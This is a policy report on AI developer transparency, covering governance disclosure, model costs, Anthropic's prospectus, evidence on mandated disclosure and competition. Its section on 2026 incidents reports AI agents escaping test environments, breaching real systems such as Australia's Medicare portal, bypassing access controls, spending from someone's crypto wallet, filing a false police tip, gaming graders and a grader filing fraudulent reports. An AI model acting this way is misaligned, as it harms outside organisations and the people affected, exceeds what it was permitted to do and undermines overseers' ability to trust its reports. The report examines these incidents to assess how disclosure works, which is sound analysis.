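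Publishing a whistleblowing policy helps because engineers have to decide whether to report a concern before they know how the company will respond. They need to know who will read the report, whether it can go to a regulator, and what will happen to their unvested shares. Outsiders can compare a published policy with the law, and they will notice if the company weakens the policy. Figures on how many reports staff made, and how many led to a change, would show whether staff trust the policy.

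### What developers disclose about their own governance

The 2025 edition of the Index added indicators on how developers organise themselves, in order to assess the companies as well as their technology, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Several of them bear directly on governance:

- how the company organises the employees who build and release the model
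- how it divides computing power among its teams
- what the model cost to build
- whether an internal or external body reviews the model before release
- whether the company discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers
- what commitments it has made to governments

IBM came closest to full disclosure, scoring 95 out of 100 and satisfying six indicators that no other company did. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, both gave a figure for what their models cost. Across the whole Index, OpenAI outscored Anthropic only on rewards for finding flaws and on how long it keeps user data, neither of which is a governance item. American companies disclosed more about accountability than foreign ones did.

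The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned, on average, about five times as many upstream points as the other nine. Upstream points cover topics such as cost, staffing and computing power. Business customers can ask for these facts before they sign a contract, which may explain part of the difference. But IBM and Writer also have less to lose than OpenAI or Google from revealing how they build the most advanced models.

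These indicators measure whether a company has described its arrangements, so a company can earn a point for an oversight body that has never stopped a release. To judge the body, a reader would need to know who appoints its members, what evidence they see, and how often managers have overruled them.

### What a model costs

IBM estimated that Granite 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, cost $10 million to build. The company Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million. These are small sums for the industry. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and the leading developers have since spent far more.

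A cost figure is only useful if readers know what it covers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people repeated the number as the cost of building a leading model. In January 2025, as DeepSeek's next model drew attention, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, partly because investors feared that advanced AI would need fewer chips. A standard breakdown of costs into the final training run, experiments, data and salaries would have made the figure harder to misread.

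Cost figures for the largest models would help investors work out whether a loss comes from a bad business or a growing one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a stylised example in a 2025 interview with John Collison. A company spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion on a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third.

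| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's annual losses grow from $100 million to $8 billion even though each finished model earns twice what it cost. Investors who see only annual accounts cannot distinguish this company from one whose models never earn back their costs. If the company disclosed costs and revenue for each model, investors could check whether the pattern held and whether the third model had to earn $20 billion to continue it.

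The same figures would help test a safety commitment. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the company's promise to pause is not very credible. Investors who knew a model's cost and how soon rivals were likely to overtake it could do a rough version of that calculation themselves.

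### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 shows how much a disclosure law can add to what a developer publishes by choice. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing gave the public its first detailed look at the company's finances, although parts of it had already leaked. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times that of the same period in 2025. The operating loss, which excludes the revaluation of Anthropic's notes, was $693 million.

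Other facts showed how much Anthropic depends on a few companies. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Nearly half of revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Ortutay reported $900 billion. These figures probably cover different sets of obligations, so readers need some skill to interpret even a document that lawyers and auditors have checked.

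Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At that rate, such customers would account for $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's revenue. Investors need this number because the company could lose that revenue when it closes the accounts. It is also useful to people worried about misuse, who otherwise seldom see how the company enforces its rules, though they cannot learn from the estimate what the customers did or whether anyone was hurt.

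Securities law requires companies to disclose facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It has no general requirement for a developer to list its training data, report the energy each model used, or publish the results of its risk tests. These facts belong in a prospectus only if they matter to the value of the shares. To cover the risks to everyone else, Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement". For workplaces, the statement would describe who checks the AI's output and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

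Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue to recover their losses if the prospectus contained an important false statement, without having to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. A worker or patient harmed by a model has no claim under that law, however misleading the prospectus was, and would have to sue under other laws, such as those on negligence or defective products.

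The warnings did not put buyers off either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), and the shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. Investors may have judged the risks acceptable. They may also have reasoned that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they owned the shares. They also accepted weak voting rights, and past returns give them some reason to. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

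### Developers that have not filed

Sam Altman explained OpenAI's delay in listing by calling September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). It had lowered both the amount and the valuation after investors showed less interest than it had hoped.

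American law generally lets a private company stay out of this system until it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who do not meet a test of wealth or expertise. An investment fund can count as one holder however many people have money in it, and employees who received shares as pay do not count. A company can therefore have a billion users and remain below the threshold.

Some other developers are already part of listed companies. SpaceX went public in June 2026 after absorbing xAI, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong that January. Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Alibaba have published accounts for years. But a large company can report AI together with its other businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports much of the cost of developing its general AI models under shared corporate expenses, so shareholders cannot tell from its accounts what a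 Gemini model cost.

### Whether mandatory disclosure changes what companies do

Some of the best evidence comes from a change in American law in 1964, when Congress extended federal disclosure rules to the larger companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Companies on the main stock exchanges had been subject to the rules since 1934. In *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (2006), Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the over-the-counter companies that had to change most with listed companies that the law did not affect, adjusting for differences such as size and recent performance.

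Between the time the law was proposed and the date it took effect, shares of the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 per cent more than those of the comparison group. They also rose about 3.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. Because companies complied at different times, it is less likely that some other event in the market explains the gains.

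Share prices measure what the rules were worth to investors. Greenstone and his coauthors could not tell how much of the gain came from better management and how much moved from insiders to other shareholders. They did conclude that mandatory disclosure leads managers to focus more narrowly on shareholder value. That focus benefits a saver who owns the shares, but it could harm a writer whose work a developer copied, because well-informed shareholders may press the company to do more of anything profitable.

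A study of mine safety is a better test of whether disclosure benefits people who are not investors. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that report to the SEC to include safety violations and deaths in their financial reports. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett, in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. After the rule, citations for violations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9 per cent.

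The safety records were already on a government website, but the rule brought them to investors' attention, and the stock market's reactions suggest that many investors had not known what they contained. A disclosure addressed to shareholders therefore protected miners, though it also reduced output somewhat. This supports Chakravorti's proposal more directly than the 1964 study does. Investors with holdings in several industries have another reason to care about disclosure, since a pension fund that owns shares in a developer probably also owns shares in the banks and hospitals that a faulty model could damage.

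Safety problems were easier to record in mines than they are in AI. Federal inspectors visited the mines and wrote the citations, and an injury happened at a known place to a worker with a known employer. No inspectorate keeps similar records for foundation models. If a clinic's model contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the clinic and the patient may not realize that the model was at fault, and the developer may never hear of it. Developers can report only the harms they notice, so a rule requiring them to disclose AI harms in annual reports might make the company that looked hardest appear the most dangerous.

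## The case from preventing and reducing harm

Wan and colleagues consider transparency necessary for a second goal, reducing the harm that AI does to society. The mining study offers some support, since injuries fell after owners had to report their safety records to shareholders. But disclosure reduces harm only if it leads someone to act differently.

### Five routes from a fact to less harm

Suppose many clinics use a model to draft letters, and the model sometimes drops the decimal point from a drug dose, turning 2.5 milligrams into 25. The developer's testers notice the fault, and the company discloses it publicly.

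A clinic that reads the notice can stop using the model for prescriptions or have a nurse check every dose. This works only if the clinic hears about the fault before it hurts a patient, understands it, and has another way to write its letters. The patient can do much less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may use an application without knowing that it runs on a foundation model.

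Researchers might repeat the company's test with children's doses, or in Spanish, and find that the fault is worse than the company thought. To do this, they need access to the model, a description of the original test, and permission. Many developers' terms of service prohibit this kind of research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues argue that outside researchers are worth protecting because they number in the thousands, come from many more backgrounds than a developer's staff, and have no commercial ties to the company.

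Other developers can check whether their own models drop decimal points. This is useful because different models often share faults. For example, text that bypasses one language model's safeguards often works on others. For these checks to work, the notice has to explain what caused the fault, and the other developers have to be willing to look for a problem they might then have to admit.

A medicines regulator could warn every hospital at once or restrict what clinics use the model for. It would need legal authority over the product, staff who understand it, and enough reports to tell a pattern from a single mistake. These reports need not be public. NASA, for example, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the US aviation regulator.

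The company might test doses more carefully because it knows outsiders will see the results. This can work even if few people read the results, but only if managers expect a bad result to have consequences for them and can't avoid those consequences by skipping the test or choosing an easier one.

Several routes help, but most start with the developer noticing the fault. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it notices and publishes, and that each of the five routes then has an independent one-in-three chance of preventing the harm. If the developer publishes, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87 per cent, so the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.87, or 61 per cent. Ten routes would raise this only to 69 per cent, and no number of routes could raise it above 70.

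### What secrecy did in older industries

The 2023 edition of the Index warned that transparency was declining as foundation models spread, and compared this with the opacity of earlier digital technologies, especially social media. In the best-known case, Facebook learned from a newspaper report in December 2015 that an academic had passed its users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It did not tell the affected users, up to 87 million people, until 2018. It later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that, in the intervening years, it had told investors only that such misuse could happen.

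An announcement in 2015 would have let users check which other apps had their information, and regulators could have started investigating more than two years sooner. It could not have recovered the data already taken.

Facebook also kept its research on teenagers to itself. In September 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, which many readers probably didn't realize. Still, the publicity led the company to pause its plans for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks.

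Bommasani and colleagues describe longer delays in the tobacco and energy industries. Good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed it. In public, the companies stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". When Congress required a warning on cigarette packets from 1966, the industry lobbied successfully for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". It also fought a proposal in South Dakota for a skull-and-crossbones warning. In a 1998 legal settlement, the companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

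The oil industry commissioned a report in 1968 that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published an optimistic booklet about expanding fossil fuels, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could halt economic growth.

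The third history in the California report, on internet security, fits the argument for disclosure less well, because information about the problem was available but nobody with the power to fix it acted. Researchers had written openly about the weaknesses of computer networks since the 1970s. One article in 1976 documented 339 computer crimes from a single year and suggested ways to improve security. Policymakers responded to incidents one at a time, and in 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected between 5 and 10 per cent of machines on the internet within a day.

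The tobacco and energy cases show that a company can study the dangers of its product, get the right answer, and mislead the public for decades. They can't show how often this happens, because Bommasani and colleagues chose industries already notorious for their harms. Their selection would leave out a company that kept quiet about a product that turned out to be safe. It is also hard to say how much harm earlier disclosure would have prevented. Independent scientists published the link between smoking and cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the finding in 1964, yet millions of people went on smoking.

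Bommasani and colleagues add that they do not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco and oil companies to AI developers, many of which have called for transparency and published safety frameworks. The cases also differ because the tobacco companies knew what their product did, while AI developers often do not know what their models have done.

### Measured effects of disclosure

Economists have tried to measure the effects of disclosure by comparing places or companies that had to disclose with similar ones that did not. In 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness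 fell by 20 per cent. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall in admissions, so Jin and Leslie concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

Restaurant hygiene grading was for years one of the most cited successes of disclosure, but the finding that it reduced illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, and illness fell across the region as the outbreak faded. The same method showed the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher inspection scores are weaker evidence, because inspectors may have become more generous once a poor grade could drive customers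 away.

The mining study by Christensen and his coauthors is more convincing, because it compared mines in the same industry under the same federal inspectors. Customers probably had little to do with the 13 per cent fall in injuries, since few buyers choose coal based on a mine's injury rate. Managers seem to have improved safety because their investors would see the record.

Surgeons' report cards show how disclosure can do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons can also lower their death rate by declining to operate on the sickest patients, because the adjustment misses some of what a doctor can see at the bedside.

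David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using American insurance records for elderly people from 1987 to 1994. They compared the two states that had report cards with the others. They followed everyone who had a heart attack, including those who never had surgery, so surgeons could not affect the result by choosing their patients. In the states with report cards, the people who received bypasses were healthier than before, with roughly 4 to 5 per cent less hospital use in the previous year relative to other states. Hospitals and patients were also better matched. Overall, though, costs rose and patients did worse, especially the sickest. They concluded that the report cards had made people worse off, at least in the short run.

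Developers could respond in the same way. If outsiders judged a model by how often it gave dangerous medical advice, the company could train it to refuse most medical questions. The model's score would improve, but patients would go without answers they needed. A company that expected criticism for every incident it reported could search less thoroughly for incidents. Disclosure rules can reduce both problems by requiring a second number, such as how often the model refuses harmless questions or how many records the company searched for incidents.

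### What developers publish about risk before release

A clinic choosing a model would want to see the results of its risk tests before signing a contract. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies published the results of their pre-release risk evaluations when they released the model, and only three published evidence that their safeguards work. The others may have run good tests and kept the results private, or published them later, but neither would help a customer deciding on the day of release.

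The shortage of evidence about safeguards is the more serious gap. Several companies have said they needed safeguards to reduce the risk of biological misuse enough to release a model. Those releases were sound only if the safeguards worked. Outsiders learn little about this from a statement that a filter exists. They would learn more from knowing how many hours skilled testers spent trying to get past the filter and how often they succeeded, which a company could publish without revealing the testers' methods.

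The 2024 edition found a similar pattern. According to Bommasani and colleagues, developers earned on average 47 per cent of the available points for disclosing risks, 31 per cent for disclosing what they did to reduce them, and only 15 per cent for disclosing their models' effects on society after release. The indicators changed in 2025, so these figures do not establish a trend.

### The incidents of 2026

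In 2026, developers discovered that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had been entering and altering other organisations' systems. Much of this happened while the developers were training, testing or using the models internally.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
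| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| An earlier Claude model enters another system | January | August | By September 9 | September 9 |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | By September 24 |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 | October 9 |

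One company's disclosure can prompt another to look for similar problems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found in 141,006 test runs. In the tests, Claude was asked to break into a simulated network and told that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests, it did have access, and it broke into real organisations. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

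That search missed some test runs, including one with a break-in from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The same firm had built all four tests and made the same kind of mistake in each. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time and told the firm, they might have closed the connection before the other three. A private message would have been enough for that, but a public report could also have prompted OpenAI and others to check their own tests.

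Testers outside the companies made mistakes too. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. It has since stopped doing so, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23.

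OpenAI set up a regular system of disclosure only after outsiders exposed an incident it had not disclosed. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers had pieced together the deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said it was "past time" to define standards, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reported. On September 16 it published six more cases and was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

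The Medicare breach became public the following week. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get unpublished data from a health research agency and turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run its own instructions on the server without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

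OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, as part of a review of billions of agent runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Australia's Medicare, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. By September 24, the government had announced the breach (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was complaining that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

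The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 to tell anyone in Australia. If it had told the agency on August 12, staff could have closed the security hole about four weeks sooner, before someone with worse intentions found it. The notice had to be private at first, because announcing an open hole would have invited attacks. A phone call to the agency's security chief would also have avoided the wait in a public inbox. Faster notice would not have prevented the breach, but news of it prompted the government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The breach also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

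On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the names of the affected organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so most readers have to trust that judgement.

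On July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

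Earlier notice would therefore have changed little for that investigation. But if the spam filter had missed the tip, detectives could have spent those 81 days following a false lead, and only Anthropic could have told them where it came from. Publishing the case in July could also have warned other developers not to let models submit forms on live websites during tests.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the earliest dated from January and most from May or June, and that the company noticed or disclosed them months later. OpenAI had just added four cases from June, three of which it learned of only in August or September. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on June 26, a model found someone else's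 cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

A rule requiring prompt disclosure would have made no difference over the summer in the three cases that OpenAI had not noticed. Better monitoring would have helped, because it could have allowed the company to tell the wallet's owner in June, if it could find them, and to warn the operators of the government website that its controls did not work.

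Slow detection can also make later models worse. OpenAI used another model to grade the agent that took the hospital data, and the grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good grade. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writing about the Hugging Face break-in, argued that OpenAI's agents had probably been earning rewards for cheating that the scoring program did not detect. If so, each undetected case could have made further cheating more likely.

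OpenAI says it has now blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and monitors all of that activity for misbehaviour. If it had investigated the January case promptly and published what it learned, it and other developers might have made such changes before May. In the most recent case, on October 6, one of the automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. That case was public within ten days.

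## The case from competition

A clinic whose model gets drug doses wrong can protect its patients by switching to another developer's model, but only if it can tell which model is better. Wan and colleagues' third reason for transparency is that it promotes competition, which combines three claims about different groups. If buyers can compare models, developers have to compete on quality. If firms that build products on a model know how much they depend on it, they can negotiate better terms or keep a second supplier ready. If new entrants and competition authorities can see who controls data, computing power and distribution, the entrants can look for a way into the market and the authorities can stop a company from shutting others out.

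### Comparing models before buying

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains what can go wrong when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. In a version of Akerlof's example, the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. If everyone could see each car's quality, every car would sell. But suppose buyers can't see it and offer $1,000. Only owners who value their cars at less than that accept, so the average car on offer is worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer. Buyers would lose $250 on average, so they offer less, and the owners of the best remaining cars stop selling too. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most 75% of that price to a buyer, so no cars sell.

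Buyers of AI models are better off, because they can try a model cheaply before committing to it. A bank can run a thousand old customer queries through two models in an afternoon and compare the answers. But this test won't show how the models handle very rare cases, whether their safeguards would stop a skilled attacker, or whether a developer trained its model on pirated books. A developer that spends money on these hidden qualities may be unable to charge more for them, while a rival that neglects them can undercut it. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names can help. For instance, several developers promise to cover the costs if someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over a model's output.

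Many buyers also rely on published test scores. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies, all but Midjourney, reported capability test results. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. These details matter because a score depends on how the tester words the questions, how many attempts the model gets and how a program reads the answers. If one company gives its model a single attempt at each question and another reports the best of ten, their scores aren't comparable.

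Outside testers can solve much of this problem by running the same tests on every model. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* compares models using data from one such tester, the firm Artificial Analysis. But outside testers usually can't see the training data, so they can't measure how much it overlaps with the test questions. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap.

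Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them were in a model's training data. The model gets most of those right from memory.

| Questions | Number | Share correct | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| New to the model | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 70.5% | 705 |

A rival model that had seen none of the questions and answered 66 per cent correctly would look worse, though it is better at new problems. If the first developer disclosed only the number of overlapping questions, buyers could work out a range for its model's true score. If the model got all 300 overlapping questions right, it answered 405 of the other 700 correctly, or 58 per cent. If seeing the questions made no difference, its true score is 70.5 per cent. The rival's 66 falls inside that range, so buyers would also need the first model's score on the 700 new questions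 to rank the two.

The inflation of public test scores varies between models. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public test. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, while many leading models did about as well on both sets. Buyers therefore can't assume that every score is inflated, or subtract a standard amount from each.

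Token prices can mislead buyers too. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The OECD points out that AI agents use far more tokens for each task, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price of a token falls. If one model costs half as much per token as another but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50 per cent more.

Some buyers also want to compare how much energy models use. *Competition issues surrounding the energy and environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 study by France's competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence), describes the available data as patchy, hard to compare and sometimes contradictory. The authority thinks demand for "frugal" AI, which needs fewer resources, could help smaller companies compete with the largest. But a small developer gains little from an efficient model if customers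 can't tell that it is efficient. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the authority warned that companies could hinder competition by refusing to disclose this data, particularly if they are dominant or refuse in parallel. In the 2025 Index, ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the environmental impact of building their models.

### Depending on someone else's model

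A firm that builds a product on a foundation model writes prompts that suit the model, tests the results and connects its own software to the developer's. Once the firm has done this work, switching is expensive, so developers compete hardest for its business before it commits. The firm therefore needs to know before it signs how the developer will treat it afterwards.

A new version of a model can break a product built on it, even if the model has improved. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In March 2023, 52 per cent of its answers to programming problems ran without editing. In June only 10 per cent did, mainly because the newer version added formatting marks around the code. A person could delete the marks in seconds, but a product that passed the answers straight to another program would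 have stopped working.

A versioning protocol sets out how a developer numbers its versions, whether customers can stay on an old version, and when the developer will retire it. Every company in the 2025 Index published a change log, but six had no versioning protocol: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. A change log covers only changes already made, so customers can't use it to prepare for them. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to move. In 2025, it told Wan and colleagues that it did not publicly disclose a protocol for its Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model with its life-cycle stage.

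The gap matters less for DeepSeek and Meta, because their scored models had open weights. A firm with its own copy of a model can keep running it after the developer stops supporting it. But a developer that releases the weights of one model may not release those of the next. Mistral released the weights of its 7B model, which the Index scored in 2024, but not those of Medium 3, which it scored in 2025.

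Retirement dates matter because testing a replacement takes time. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users of Codex, its programming model, three days' notice that it would shut off access. Researchers protested that they would no longer be able to repeat published experiments, and OpenAI kept the model available to them. With the same notice, a hospital supplier that needed three months to retest its software would have had to take its product offline or run it on an untested model.

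A developer can also change what customers get, without changing the version number, by quantizing the model. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits, so the developer can run it on fewer chips. The rounding often does little harm, but it can make a model worse at some tasks. A firm that tested the full model and later received a compressed one might blame its own software for the errors. The same model could also behave differently on two cloud services if they quantize it differently. The 2025 Index therefore covers whether developers disclose the quantization of the model they serve through their main channels.

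A firm may use two suppliers to protect itself, but this works poorly if both suppliers' models derive from the same original, since both models could share its faults. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed which other models theirs derived from. The firm might also want to know whether a competitor gets access to better models. The OECD warns that developers could favour large incumbents by giving only some customers their most capable models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave anyone specialised access and roughly how many users had it.

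Disclosure helps these firms less than a contract would. A developer can usually change a published policy, and a small customer that learns it has 30 days to move may be unable to negotiate for 90 days. But the customer can consider the notice period when it chooses a supplier, and developers that offer longer notice can win its business.

### Who controls data, chips and distribution

The number of developers is a poor guide to how competitive the market is. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in April 2026, up from nine in January 2024, and the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. But many developers depend on the same suppliers. In 2023, three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for AI processors. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 US government report, warned that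 open-weight models could make the market look more diverse than it was while a few companies controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff.

A new entrant needs to know which suppliers are still available. If it knows that a publisher has licensed its archive exclusively to another developer, it can stop planning to use that archive. Only IBM disclosed the sources of its licensed data. Nine companies named their computing provider, but six of them were established firms using their own clusters. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

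The entrant also needs to know roughly how much it must spend, and on what. IBM's Granite model cost $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and only $2 million on the final round of pretraining. Another developer, Writer, spent about $6 million on computing and $1.5 million on research. A start-up that budgeted only for chips could run out of money if its costs turned out more like IBM's.

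Competition authorities have said, though often in general terms, that they too lack some of this information. The OECD says that data on market shares is difficult to obtain and recommends more market transparency. Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, supports a permanent function for monitoring new digital technologies. France's Autorité de la concurrence was more specific in its energy study, where it said that without reliable public data, a handful of companies could gain a key advantage from being the only ones with access to such data. In its July 2026 opinion on AI agents, Autorité de la concurrence (2026) encouraged public authorities to make sure that users can compare offers. The press release for that opinion, *AI agents*, says that the leading firms together held more than 84 per cent of the market.

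Many authorities can demand documents instead of waiting for companies to publish them. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, and could give those providers sensitive information that others lacked. This power weakens the claim that authorities need public disclosure, but disclosure still helps them decide where to look. In 2024 the UK's authority found more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving six large technology companies, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*, and no authority can investigate all of them at once. Speed also matters. Matthias Kullas of cep, the think tank that published *Competition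 at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026), calls antitrust proceedings "too slow for exponential technologies". Companies trying to enter the market, unlike authorities, cannot demand documents.

### When publishing prices raised them

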